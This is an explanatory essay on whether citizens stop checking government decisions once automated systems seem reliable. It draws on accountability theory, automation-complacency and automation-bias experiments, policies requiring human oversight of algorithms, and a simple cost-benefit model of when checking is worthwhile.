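# Do citizens stop watching government when automated decisions seem reliable?

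## How citizens watch government, and what automated decisions change

Public agencies make millions of decisions about individual people, such as who gets a benefit, how much tax a household owes, and which family a social worker visits. Officials used to make nearly all of these decisions by hand. Software now makes many of them with little or no involvement from officials. Some of this software applies fixed rules written by programmers, and some uses a statistical model that learned patterns from past cases.

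One worry is that people may stop checking automated decisions that seem to work. They may question fewer letters, make fewer complaints and take less interest in what the agency does. Mistakes would then last longer, and the officials in charge would be held to account less often. Psychologists have found a similar pattern, called automation complacency, in people who operate machines. These operators check a system less often than its risk of failure warrants, and so miss failures. Citizens may not behave like operators, since most never watched government the way a pilot watches an instrument panel. It therefore helps to start with how they do watch it.

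"Citizen monitoring" means anything people do to find and report faults in government, including reading their own tax assessment, complaining, appealing, following the news, campaigning and voting based on the government's performance.

### Holding an official to account

Accountability is a loose term, which Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, likened to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposed a narrow definition that one can check against the facts. An actor (an official or agency) owes an account to a forum, such as a minister, parliament, court, audit office or journalist. The actor first explains and justifies what it did. The forum then asks about the facts and whether the conduct was legitimate. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

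The consequences need not be formal penalties. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anybody but can still be very effective at getting a wrong put right. For a politician, having to explain a failure on television may be consequence enough. Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them because the possibility of consequences, even if nobody imposes any, distinguishes being held to account from merely handing over information.

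This definition excludes transparency and public consultation, which people often call accountability. Transparency gives a forum information it can use, but an agency could publish all the code for its benefits software and still not be accountable if no forum reads the code and asks about it. Public consultation doesn't qualify because it happens before a decision rather than after it.

Under this definition, an ordinary citizen is seldom the forum, except on election day. The rest of the time, citizens mostly bring wrong decisions to a forum, such as an ombudsman or a court, by complaining. The software cannot be the actor, because it has no conduct to justify and no career to lose. Some person or agency therefore has to answer for its output, and some forum needs a reason to call them in.

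### Fire alarms and police patrols

The best-known account of where that reason comes from is about the United States Congress. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) argued that scholars who had long criticised Congress for neglecting its duty to supervise government agencies were looking for the wrong kind of supervision. It claimed that Congress prefers fire-alarm oversight to police-patrol oversight. Police-patrol oversight means inspecting a sample of an agency's actions whether or not anyone has complained. Fire-alarm oversight means giving aggrieved people a way to complain, for instance by writing a requirement for regular public hearings into the law, and then waiting for them to use it.

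Zaller (2003), in *A New Standard of News Quality*, quotes their main argument for fire alarms over police patrols. Legislators on patrol spend much of their time examining actions that break no rule, and they are likely to miss violations anyway because they can examine only a small sample. Alarms require almost nothing of the legislator. They may also deter violations, since an agency that expects its clients to complain has a reason to follow the rules. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still has a section on police patrols and fire alarms in its current oversight manual for Congress.

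Nearly all oversight by citizens is of the fire-alarm kind, and citizens have stronger reasons than Congress to rely on it. A claimant sees only the decision in her own case, and privacy law prevents her from sampling her neighbours' files. She also has little incentive to look further because, as Cameron and Gordon (2021) point out in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, a citizen who monitors officials provides a benefit that everyone else enjoys without the effort. Individuals mostly react to problems, although auditors and some journalists and campaign groups can patrol for them.

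How well this works depends on who complains and why. Cameron and Gordon draw on the economist Canice Prendergast's model of agencies that hand out benefits and services. Clients complain when an agency refuses them something, but not when it grants them something, even if they had no right to it. So people will complain about a program that wrongly refuses them, provided they can tell the refusal was wrong, but not about one that wrongly pays them.

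The forum then has to believe the complaint. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, notes that the groups that raise alarms by definition have a stake in the outcome, so their reports are not automatically credible. She is commenting on a model by Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins, in which a report can be believed if the person making it has given something up to do so, faces a penalty for lying, or is known to want the same thing as the listener. A trade association with a reputation to protect does fairly well by these tests, while a single person who writes in to say that the computer got her case wrong does rather badly. Cameron and Gordon find something similar in elections, where an alarm from a challenger can inform voters very well, but only if they can verify it with almost no effort. Verifying that a learned model has misjudged someone is rarely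 that easy.

Bawn also points out that how hard it is to sound an alarm depends on how legislators design the agency. A government that replaces a counter clerk with an automated letter changes how people can complain as well as how it makes decisions, whether or not it means to. If the letter gives no reasons and no name to contact, complaints may fall even if people are watching just as closely.

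In some places, public scrutiny of government was never strong. Seifter (2018) found that American state agencies are generally less transparent than federal ones, and that watchdog groups and a shrinking state-level press follow them less closely. States run unemployment insurance and much of the rest of American welfare, so scrutiny is weaker in programs where automated decisions affect many people.

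### The citizen who scans

None of this requires citizens to study government closely, and Michael Schudson, a historian and sociologist of the American press, thought nobody should expect them to. In *Changing Concepts of Democracy*, a talk at MIT, Schudson (1998) traced the ideal of the well-informed voter to reformers of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Voters in colonial Virginia had assented to the local gentry, and voters in the mid-nineteenth century turned out for their party much as people now support a college team. He cited California's 1996 voter guide as the point where the ideal becomes absurd.

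His alternative is the "monitorial" citizen, who scans for danger instead of trying to read everything. He compares this citizen to parents beside a swimming pool, who keep an eye on the scene and are ready to move if something goes wrong, but are not collecting information about their children. He defends this as a sensible division of labour, in the same way that nobody pasteurises their own milk because farms, processors and government inspectors see to it.

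The milk example shows how much the model depends on other people's work, since Schudson's citizen can relax because inspectors are working. The pool example works because parents can plainly see a child in trouble, whereas a miscalculated housing benefit reaches one person by letter and looks exactly like a correct one. Later writers have given the term a more active meaning. *Monitorial Citizenship* (Graeff, 2019) describes people who collect evidence on an issue, share it through networks and campaign on it, helped by smartphones and the internet. That is closer to a patrol, though it presumably takes much more commitment than glancing at the headlines.

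Zaller turned Schudson's idea into a standard for news. He thought that most critics of journalism judged it by a "Full News" standard, under which the press should give citizens enough information to form opinions on all the major issues of the day. He considered this unrealistic because following politics takes time that people would rather spend on other things. The voters who switch sides between elections also tend to be the ones who know least, so heavier news might drive away the people whose votes change results. He argued that news should instead work like a burglar alarm, with loud, dramatic and entertaining coverage of problems that need attention, at irregular intervals and not too often. He saw a risk that reporters would wait until small problems had become large ones, so he wanted them to look for problems early, while accepting that they cannot report every potential one.

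W. Lance Bennett, another political scientist, thought this got the problem backwards. In *The Burglar Alarm That Just Keeps Ringing* (2003), he argued that American news already sounded alarms constantly, many of them false. His main example is crime. In the early 1990s, coverage of violent crime rose while the murder rate was falling. Politicians took up the issue, and new sentencing laws sent large numbers of people to prison, often for fairly minor offences. Meanwhile, audiences tired of the alarms and turned away from the news.

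Bennett's other objection, which bears more directly on automated decisions, is that Zaller's standard makes no provision for a real problem that sets off no alarm. Reporters pick up a story most readily when officials are fighting about it in public, and some subjects are too complicated or too expensive to investigate without that prompt. Relying on alarms therefore means taking silence as a sign that government is working, when it may only mean that nobody powerful has quarrelled. Faults in automated decisions seem likely to go unreported because they are technical, they scatter across thousands of unconnected people, and the agency, its minister and its software supplier all have reasons to keep quiet. Zaller and Bennett's arguments give a reason to expect trouble, but they concerned American newspapers and television at the turn of the century, and neither writer tested anything on software.

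### How much of the decision the software makes

An automated decision is one that software makes, wholly or largely, about a person or case. Decisions made largely by software vary widely, and they are easiest to classify by how much a human still does.

In the lightest form of automation, software gives advice. Judges in Wisconsin may see a risk score from the COMPAS program before sentencing someone, and the state's supreme court ruled in 2016 that they may consider the score but not let it determine the sentence. With more automation, software proposes a decision and a human signs it off. Polish job centres worked this way from 2014 to 2019. A program sorted each unemployed person into one of three profiles, which settled what help that person could get, and a clerk could change the profile. With full automation, no human takes part in the individual case. Since 2017, German tax offices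 have been able to issue income-tax assessments that no official has looked at.

These boundaries are not firm in practice. When a judge always follows the score, the score effectively decides the case, and a clerk with two minutes per case may sign whatever appears on the screen. The person who receives the letter usually cannot tell which arrangement produced it, so it is hard for her to adjust how carefully she checks it.

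The German example also shows that full automation of narrow, rule-bound decisions is not new. Governments have now begun to propose much wider automation. The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan so far. In April 2026, its Cabinet announced that it would move half of the government's sectors, services and operations to "agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one, within two years. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the country's prime minister expects such systems to support decisions, manage operations and evaluate the government's own results. The Dubai Media Office reports that the Cabinet later approved a first list of services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, along with a programme to train 80,000 federal employees. The minister in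 charge repeated the target at a staff workshop in June, according to Sharjah24's *UAE targets 50% adoption of agentic AI across government by 2028* (2026).

All of this is still a plan, and "half" is hard to define, since a chatbot that books appointments and a program that refuses residence permits might each count as one service. The Cabinet will assess ministers and directors general over the two years, partly on how fast they adopt the new systems. This arrangement fits Bovens's definition quite well, but the conduct they must answer for is adoption. The April announcement contains no target for wrong decisions and no route of appeal. The Emirates are also a poor place to test a claim about voters, since federal ministers there do not face election. The plan is better evidence of how much a government is willing to automate than of how automation affects citizens.

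### The claim, link by link

The worry about citizens and automation is really a chain of four claims:

1. Automated decisions seem reliable to the people who live under them.
2. Because they seem reliable, citizens pay less attention.
3. Because citizens pay less attention, they report fewer faults.
4. Because fewer reports arrive, government corrects less and answers for less.

The word "seem" in the first link refers to apparent reliability, which is how rarely a system appears to err to the people watching it. This can differ a great deal from how rarely it actually errs.

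Each link can fail even if the others hold. People may distrust government software from the start, or not know that software decided their case and so form no view of its reliability. Attention may not fall much if most people were only ever scanning, in Schudson's sense. Complaints may depend more on harm than on attention, since someone whose rent money doesn't arrive will notice however much she trusted the system. An agency that patrols its own decisions, or has an auditor who does, can find errors that no citizen reports.

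The third link is especially hard to test because complaints also fall when decisions improve. In an invented example, an agency makes a million decisions a year and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. One in ten of the people it wrongs complains, so its 20,000 errors produce 2,000 complaints. After it automates, complaints drop to 1,000. The software may have halved the number of errors to 10,000, or there may still be 20,000 errors, with only one wronged person in twenty now complaining. The complaint figures would be the same either way, but a random sample of 5,000 decisions, checked by hand, would turn up about 50 errors in the first case and about 100 in the second.

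## How people stop checking machines that usually work

Most of the evidence that people pay less attention to a system once it seems reliable comes from studies of people operating machines. Since the late 1980s, psychologists have sat volunteers in front of simulated cockpits and radar screens, let a computer do part of the work, and then had the computer fail without warning to see whether the volunteers noticed. Their task was very different from that of a claimant reading a letter about her housing benefit, but the experiments show fairly specifically when people stop checking, so we can ask whether citizens are in a similar position.

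### The flight simulator

When air traffic control was due to get software that would warn controllers of upcoming problems and suggest what to do, some people feared that controllers who relied on it would get worse at noticing its occasional failures. An early study, Thackray and Touchstone's *A comparison of detection efficiency on an air traffic control monitoring task* (1989), tested this with a simulated radar screen, giving only some participants the computer's help. The software failed twice during a long session, and participants who had it caught the problems about as well as those who had worked without it throughout.

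Four years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave people more to do and got a very different result. Across two experiments, 40 people worked on a desktop flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. By hand, they kept the aircraft on track and managed its fuel. The computer monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and participants had to step in whenever it missed one.

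The researchers defined the computer's reliability as the percentage of malfunctions it caught. For some participants this percentage stayed constant, either high or low, and for others it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes the two groups' detection rates differed widely. Participants whose computer had constant reliability caught 33 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose computer's reliability varied caught 82 per cent.

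The study compared people whose computer performed steadily with people whose computer's performance changed. The steady group included people whose computer was steadily poor, so the result does not show that people check good machines less than bad ones. One plausible reading is that a change in the computer's performance reminds people to check it, and that without such changes they gradually check less.

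The researchers also tested people who had no manual jobs and only watched the systems. These people caught nearly every failure, whether or not the computer's reliability was constant. This probably explains why the 1989 study found nothing, since its participants had only the radar screen to watch.

The 1993 design is open to criticism because the computer failed many times in each session, which real systems seldom do. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail only once. People with several tasks to do often missed that failure, especially if it came late in the session. Bagheri and Jamieson returned to the flight simulation in 2004 with different levels of reliability, and found that people were worst at catching failures when the computer's reliability was consistently high. That condition is closer to the one citizens would face, because governments hope to have software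 that is right nearly all the time.

### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed these studies alongside separate research on how people take advice from software. They explain both sets of findings by how people divide their attention. When someone is doing several jobs, the easiest one to neglect is the one the computer seems to be handling, so she checks it a little less often. Usually nothing goes wrong, because the computer is usually right, so she gets no signal that she should go back to checking as often as before. She then checks even less often, and this can happen without her ever deciding to trust the machine.

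Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not get rid of it. Its strength depends on the person, the situation and the machine. The situation seems to matter a great deal, since people become complacent when other work competes for their attention.

Automation bias is a related problem that researchers long treated as separate from complacency, which concerns how often someone checks the machine. It means relying on the machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of other available evidence. A caseworker makes an error of omission if she leaves a file unopened because the software raised no flag, although a letter in the file shows that the family is in trouble. She makes an error of commission if she stops a payment because the software flagged it as fraud, although the payslips in front of her show that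 it is correct.

Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two problems overlap because attention is central to both. Someone who follows bad advice may never have looked at the evidence against it, or may have looked at that evidence without taking it in. They found automation bias in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. More recent work on soldiers, described below, gives some reason to doubt their conclusion about training.

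### Is complacency just a word for not noticing?

Some researchers think complacency explains very little. The accident researchers Dekker and Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that it is a "folk model", meaning a familiar word that only renames what it is supposed to explain. When an operator misses a failure, investigators conclude that he was complacent, and their evidence is that he missed the failure. No evidence could disprove this diagnosis, and it tends to blame the operator even if somebody else designed a job that few people could do well.

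Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers had tied the idea to measurable behaviour and the conditions that produce it. This seems right for laboratory research. The attention account predicts that people will miss failures only when they have other work, and the flight simulator results could have contradicted it.

The reply is weaker outside the laboratory, where usually nobody has recorded how often the person checked. Even someone who checks as often as she should will miss some failures, so a missed failure does not prove complacency without a standard for how much checking the system needed. Before calling thousands of citizens complacent for paying wrong bills without querying them, commentators would need to know how carefully those people read their bills before the software arrived, and whether an ordinary reader could have spotted the mistake.

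### Studies with AI

The flight simulator's computer was much simpler than the models that governments now buy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias persists with newer AI tools, although its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. One study it cites, a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, found that people corrected an AI's mistakes less often when correcting took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably, though the full results are more mixed.

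In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with paid online workers in the United States. Each participant looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control which were wrong and how.

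The experiment varied three things at random. Some participants had to correct any figure they marked as wrong, while others only had to mark it. Some saw three correct figures at the start, and others saw three incorrect ones. Half of the participants could also win a small bonus for accuracy.

Participants who had to supply the right figure marked fewer figures as incorrect and missed more errors. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer, and in the raw results it was slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66 per cent. The bonus made no clear difference.

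Whether the first three figures were correct or incorrect had no effect on how people treated the remaining seven. This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that a few good experiences are enough to make people careless. The evidence isn't very strong, because three figures is a short run compared with the 20 minutes that complacency took to appear in the flight simulator. The participants also had only one job to do, and people in the flight simulator stayed alert under that condition.

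A week before the task, Beck and colleagues surveyed some of the participants about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views missed more errors, and the researchers describe attitudes as the strongest predictor of performance. This result is harder to interpret because they could not assign attitudes at random, and fewer than half of the participants took the survey. Sceptical people may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that make them better at checking tables.

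Perhaps the most useful result for thinking about citizens is that people caught some kinds of error far more often than others. Participants spotted 82 per cent of the figures with wrong digits and about 77 per cent of those from the wrong year or category. They spotted only 31 per cent of the errors they could recognise only by understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. A benefit claimant may well notice that the agency has used the wrong month's wages. However carefully she checks, she is much less likely to notice that the software has applied the wrong allowance, because she would have to know the regulations.

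Online workers checking emissions tables also have little reason to care about getting it right. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of those that found it used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts on tasks unlike their own work. When experts did tasks like those in their jobs, the evidence was much weaker or absent. So some of what researchers call automation bias may be lack of effort. The emissions experiment could have tested this by offering a bonus, but it paid only 75 pence to the top tenth of participants, which may have been too little to make anyone try harder.

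### Cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, studied people who do have a professional reason to care. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice, which might be wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

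In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. When the researchers looked only at trials in which the AI was wrong, they estimated that the public followed its advice 18.2 per cent of the time and the cadets 8.3 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, knowledge of AI, attitudes towards it and skill at the task.

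Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the difference, which would contradict the earlier conclusion that training does not prevent automation bias. Their comparison cannot establish this because the two groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were better at identifying aircraft, getting 77 per cent right while practising compared with the public's 52 per cent, and far more of them were men. They also took part in 2025, whereas the public did so in 2022. Adjusting for some of these differences helps, but people who choose an army career may be harder to sway for reasons the survey did not capture.

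Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which suggests that people reject correct advice at least as often as they follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues point out that some of these rejections came from people who were confident in their first answer, so not all of them reflect distrust.

The two groups also responded differently to information about reliability. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time for the well-tested advisers and 4.6 per cent for the others, while the public's rates were almost the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. This is only one experiment, and the participants were young. But if citizens in general behave like the members of the public in this experiment, publishing test results for government software may do little to change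 how carefully they check its decisions.

The experiment could detect only errors of commission, because participants always received advice before they could change an answer. But errors of omission may be more common in welfare programs. If software fails to identify a family as entitled to a benefit, the family gets no letter and so has no decision to dispute.

Kahn and colleagues also quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors when software was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This matches the flight simulator result and extends it from watching a machine to taking its advice.

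### Officials who check the software

Many governments respond to fears about automated decisions by promising that an official will check the decisions. A citizen who believes this has a sensible reason to check less herself, like the milk drinkers in Schudson's example. It therefore matters whether officials check well.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 citizens acted as decision-makers in a setting where ordinary Dutch citizens can hold that role. They received a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some believed it came from an algorithm, and others from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. The researchers got the same result with another 904 citizens and with 1,345 civil servants.

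The researchers also tested whether people follow advice selectively, when it fits what they already believe. The 904 citizens were more likely to follow a prediction that matched an ethnic stereotype. The researchers had expected this effect to be stronger with an algorithm, because it would make prejudice seem neutral, but the effect was about as strong with the human expert.

The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch tax authorities relied on an algorithm that used nationality to predict risk. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, a public failure can make people check more carefully, at least for the kind of fault that was in the news. But the researchers had not tested civil servants before the scandal, so civil servants may never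 have behaved like the citizens.

These experiments found no automation bias, but they could have missed it. They compared trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert, so someone who trusted both too much would show no difference. A short survey experiment also gives participants little time to become complacent, whereas a caseworker may use the same software for years.

Still, the result weakens the case that automation itself makes people defer. The aircraft experiment also found no significant difference between AI and human advisers in either group. If people defer to a computer about as much as they defer to a clerk, replacing the clerk would not by itself change much. It could have an indirect effect, because clerks' work varies from day to day and some clerks are known to be careless, while software handles similar cases the same way every time. That consistency is closer to the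 condition in which the flight simulator participants stopped checking. None of the studies of officials tested this possibility.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, is much more pessimistic about checks by officials. He collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world that call for a human to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best known of these is the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions if they have significant effects. Other policies require that officials be free to depart from the algorithm's advice, and the most demanding require human involvement to be "meaningful". Washington State, for instance, requires meaningful human review of high-impact decisions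 that use facial recognition.

Green objects that these policies assume officials can do the job, when most of the research suggests that they can't do it reliably. A rule against solely automated decisions is particularly easy to satisfy. The Polish job centres described earlier might have met it because a clerk could always change the profile the program had assigned, even if the clerk lacked the time or information to know when to change it.

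He also argues that the policies do harm. They make a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt, because somebody is supposedly watching it. When it goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the official who approved the decision. Under Bovens's definition, the actor who must explain the conduct is then a junior employee who did not choose the software and may not understand how it works.

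Most of this probably holds despite the Dutch results. Oversight works only if an official can tell when the algorithm is wrong, and treating its advice like an expert's does not give her that ability. Rejecting good advice is also a failure of oversight, and the West Point cadets were no better than the public at avoiding it. The strongest counterevidence is that experts doing familiar work showed little or no automation bias. Experienced caseworkers with enough time might be an effective safeguard, though governments often automate in order to need fewer of them.

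Green wants agencies to explain in writing why an algorithm suits a particular decision, and to show evidence that any human oversight they propose will work. The public would have to review and approve both before the agency could use the algorithm. He does not want governments to abandon human oversight or algorithms altogether. Under his proposal, citizens would need to pay attention at the start, before the software has seemed reliable for long enough to put them at ease.

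### How far this applies to citizens

The effect of competing demands on attention carries over best to citizens. A citizen has to fit reading a tax assessment around her job, her children and everything else that arrived that week. Like the participant with fuel to manage, she has urgent things to do and a computer that seems to be handling this one. If she puts the assessment in a drawer without checking it and it was 200 euros too high, she probably won't find out, so she has no reason to read the next one more closely.

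Extra effort seems likely to discourage people from challenging government decisions too. In the emissions experiment, having to type in one correct figure made people report fewer errors. An appeal against a benefit decision can involve a form, supporting documents and a deadline. The extra work in the experiment also reduced false alarms, and some of the people put off appealing would likewise have been wrong to complain, but others will have had a good case.

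Citizens differ greatly from these operators. The researchers gave the operators the job of monitoring, told them what a failure looked like, and could fairly count a missed failure as a mistake. Nobody has given citizens such a job, and most of them only ever scanned for trouble, so their attention cannot fall as far. In their own cases, however, citizens may be more watchful than the operators, because people with a real stake in a task seem to be less prone to automation bias. A citizen who misses an error may lose her rent money, while a participant in a flight simulation loses nothing by missing a malfunction.

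Citizens also see much less of the system than the flight simulator participants, who could find every failure by looking at the right part of the screen. A citizen who wanted to monitor her tax office would see only her own assessment. Much of what looks like complacency in citizens could be a lack of anything to check.

Finally, citizens see very few decisions. The operators' checking declined over 20 minutes in which they could watch the computer deal with one malfunction after another. Someone who gets one tax assessment a year may take decades to get that much experience. Suppose the software gets 2 per cent of assessments wrong and she recognises every error. She would still have about an 82 per cent chance of seeing no errors in ten years. If the error rate doubled to 4 per cent, that chance would only fall to about 66 per cent. She could therefore learn very little from her own assessments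 about how reliable the software is, or whether it had got worse.

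## When it makes sense for a citizen to stop checking

A citizen who doesn't read her tax assessment may be acting sensibly. Most assessments are right, and checking takes time she could spend on other things. We would need a standard for how much checking is enough before calling her complacent, and economists have a simple one. It also helps to show when a population is better off if it stops checking, and when it becomes much worse off without noticing.

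### The price of paying attention

The economist Anthony Downs, in *Economic Theory of Political Action* (1957), started from the rule that an action makes sense if its extra benefit outweighs the extra time, money or effort it takes. Political information mostly takes time to find and absorb. A voter benefits from it only if her own vote decides the election and the better party wins as a result. That almost never happens, so learning about politics is rarely worth the time. Economists call this rational ignorance. Downs still expected voters to know something, since they pick up some information without seeking it out, from friends, the car radio or a newspaper at the barber's.

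In a passage from his book of the same year, quoted by DBx (2017) on the blog Cafe Hayek, Downs notes that each voter benefits from a well-informed electorate whether or not he is informed himself, so he, like everyone else, has a reason to leave the work to others. In 1965, the economist Mancur Olson extended the argument to large groups of all kinds. He claimed that self-interested people will not contribute to something they would all share unless they are compelled or separately rewarded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the example of air pollution, where one person who pollutes less makes no difference that she or anyone else would notice.

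These arguments apply well to watching a government program as a whole, but much less well to reading one's own letters from an agency. Someone who spends a weekend reading an audit of the benefits software does all the work, while any improvement helps every claimant. But a woman who gets a €1,000 overcharge corrected keeps the €1,000, whatever anybody else does. So rational ignorance explains why few people study how the software works, but not why they would ignore their own bills. Whether it makes sense to ignore those depends on how likely and how costly a mistake is.

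Downs also expected people with money or a strong interest at stake to keep gathering information, and he expected governments to give them more than their share of influence. For benefits software, that description seems to fit the company selling it better than the claimants.

### A rule for checking

Researchers who study how people supervise machines have faced the same question. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that an operator is complacent only if she checks the machine less often than the best strategy requires. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they share Dekker and Hollnagel's worry about blaming operators and warn that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

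The best strategy is hard to work out. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* models it for a flight simulation with one automated task, by assigning penalties to how people divide their attention. In that model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Results like this depend on the penalties the modeller assumes, and the error rate clearly does matter to a citizen who has received a decision letter.

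Her rule is to check when:

chance of an error × chance that a challenge succeeds × loss from the error > cost of checking

In an invented example, checking an agency's decision costs a citizen €30 in time and trouble, an undetected error costs the citizen €1,000, and half of all challenges to wrong decisions succeed. If 6 per cent of decisions are wrong, a check saves the citizen an average of 0.06 × 0.5 × €1,000, or €30, which is what it costs. Checking therefore pays only if the error rate is above 6 per cent.

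| Who decides | Error rate | Who checks | Errors made | Errors left | Cost to citizens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 8% | Everyone | 80,000 | 40,000 | €70 million |
| Software | 2% | Nobody | 20,000 | 20,000 | €20 million |
| Software, after drift | 10% | Nobody | 100,000 | 100,000 | €100 million |
| Software, after drift | 10% | Everyone | 100,000 | 50,000 | €80 million |

The last column adds the cost of checking to the losses from errors that nobody corrected.

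When the agency replaces officials with software that errs in 2 per cent of cases, a check is worth only €10, so everyone stops checking and complaints fall to zero. The citizens are right to stop. They are better off than before, because half as many errors remain and nobody spends an evening on paperwork.

Then the error rate drifts up to 10 per cent and nobody notices. A check would now be worth €50, but people still think it is worth €10, so they don't check. As a result, 100,000 errors remain, twice as many as if they had checked.

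Unwatched software leaves more errors than the officials did once its error rate passes 4 per cent, because 40,000 of the officials' errors remained when everyone checked. But checking doesn't pay until the rate passes 6 per cent. Between those two rates, citizens who knew the exact error rate would still be right not to check, even though more wrong decisions would stand than before. They would be better off financially because each would save the €30 cost of checking. Counting that saving, unwatched software is worse than the officials only above 7 per cent. The number of errors could still matter more if a wrong decision does harm that the €1,000 leaves out, such as an eviction.

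The example overstates the value of checking because it assumes that anyone who checks will spot an error. In the experiment with emissions tables, people spotted 31 per cent of the errors that they could recognise only by understanding the rules. If citizens did no better than that, checking would be worthwhile only above an error rate of about 19 per cent, and it would not have made sense to check the officials either.

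It never makes sense for an individual to check for an error that is smaller than the cost of checking. If a mistake costs €20 and checking costs €30, even someone who is certain that her bill is wrong would lose money by checking. An agency whose software overcharged a million households by €20 each would collect €20 million, and each household would be acting sensibly by letting it go. They would all gain if somebody forced the agency to fix the fault, but each would rather somebody else did it.

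### Why people don't notice the change

Apart from obvious failures such as a missing payment, citizens discover errors only by checking. People in the example therefore go on believing that the error rate is 2 per cent when it is actually five times as high.

People who are too suspicious of the software will eventually discover their mistake, but people who are too trusting may never do so. Suppose a man wrongly thinks that the software errs in 12 per cent of cases. He checks his letters, finds them correct year after year, and gradually relaxes. Now suppose he thinks the rate is 2 per cent when it is really 10. He doesn't check, so he never finds the errors that would change his mind.

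One person also cannot learn much from her own letters, as with the yearly tax assessments described earlier. If she checks ten decisions and finds them all correct, the true error rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent by the usual statistical standard, because at that rate she would have a 5 per cent chance of finding no errors. To rule out a rate above 6 per cent, the point at which checking becomes worthwhile, she would need to check 49 decisions and find no errors. That calculation also assumes that the error rate stays the same throughout, and she would want to find out whether it does.

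People could learn much more by pooling their results. If 1,000 citizens picked at random checked their decisions, they would find about 20 errors at an error rate of 2 per cent and about 100 at a rate of 10 per cent, a difference too large to be chance. But each of them, believing the rate to be 2 per cent, would expect to spend €30 for a benefit of €10. Together they would give up €20,000 to produce a warning that could save the whole population €20 million a year, the difference between the last two rows of the table. This is Olson's problem again, because a check that isn't worthwhile for the person making it can be very valuable to everyone else.

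The agency could publish its own error rate, but people would have to read it. In *Salience principles for democracy*, the philosopher Susanna Siegel (2021) distinguishes making information prominent from people taking it in. She argues that readers often have no prior interest in important public information and face obstacles to paying attention, even when the knowledge would be useful to them. A yearly table of error rates for housing benefit seems a good example, because few people would open it even though it would help many.

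Whether the people in the example are complacent depends on which error rate we use. If complacency means checking less than the real risk warrants, they became complacent when the rate passed 6 per cent. But they did nothing differently that day and had no evidence that anything had changed, so it seems wrong to blame them. Moray and Inagaki's remark about poor design fits better, because somebody built a system whose failures its users could not see.

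### One faulty rule, many identical errors

An error rate can rise slowly, for instance because rents and family arrangements change while the software stays the same, or it can jump. Suppose 500 officials used to make the million decisions, handling 2,000 cases each. If one official misunderstands how to treat child maintenance, she can get at most 2,000 cases wrong. If a programmer makes the same mistake, the software will repeat it in every case that involves child maintenance. If the software had previously got 80,000 of those cases right, a single update would raise the error rate from 2 to 10 per cent.

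A good record is less informative for software than for officials. When hundreds of officials make separate mistakes, one person's bad year barely changes the total, so last year's error rate is a decent guide to this year's. A program that made few mistakes last year may have acquired a faulty rule since, and its past record would not show it.

The contrast isn't absolute. Officials share training and guidance, so one badly written circular can lead a whole office to make the same mistake. Learned models can also go wrong in ways that are harder to describe than a single faulty rule.

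Identical errors are easier to correct, though. Correcting 80,000 separate mistakes by officials means reopening 80,000 files and working out what happened in each. If one rule caused all 80,000 errors, a programmer can fix the rule and rerun the cases. In principle, a single successful challenge could lead the agency to correct them all, provided it finds out why the decision was wrong and doesn't just refund one person. This gives some support to the view that most citizens can safely stop checking as long as a few continue.

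### Software doesn't slack, but its owners can

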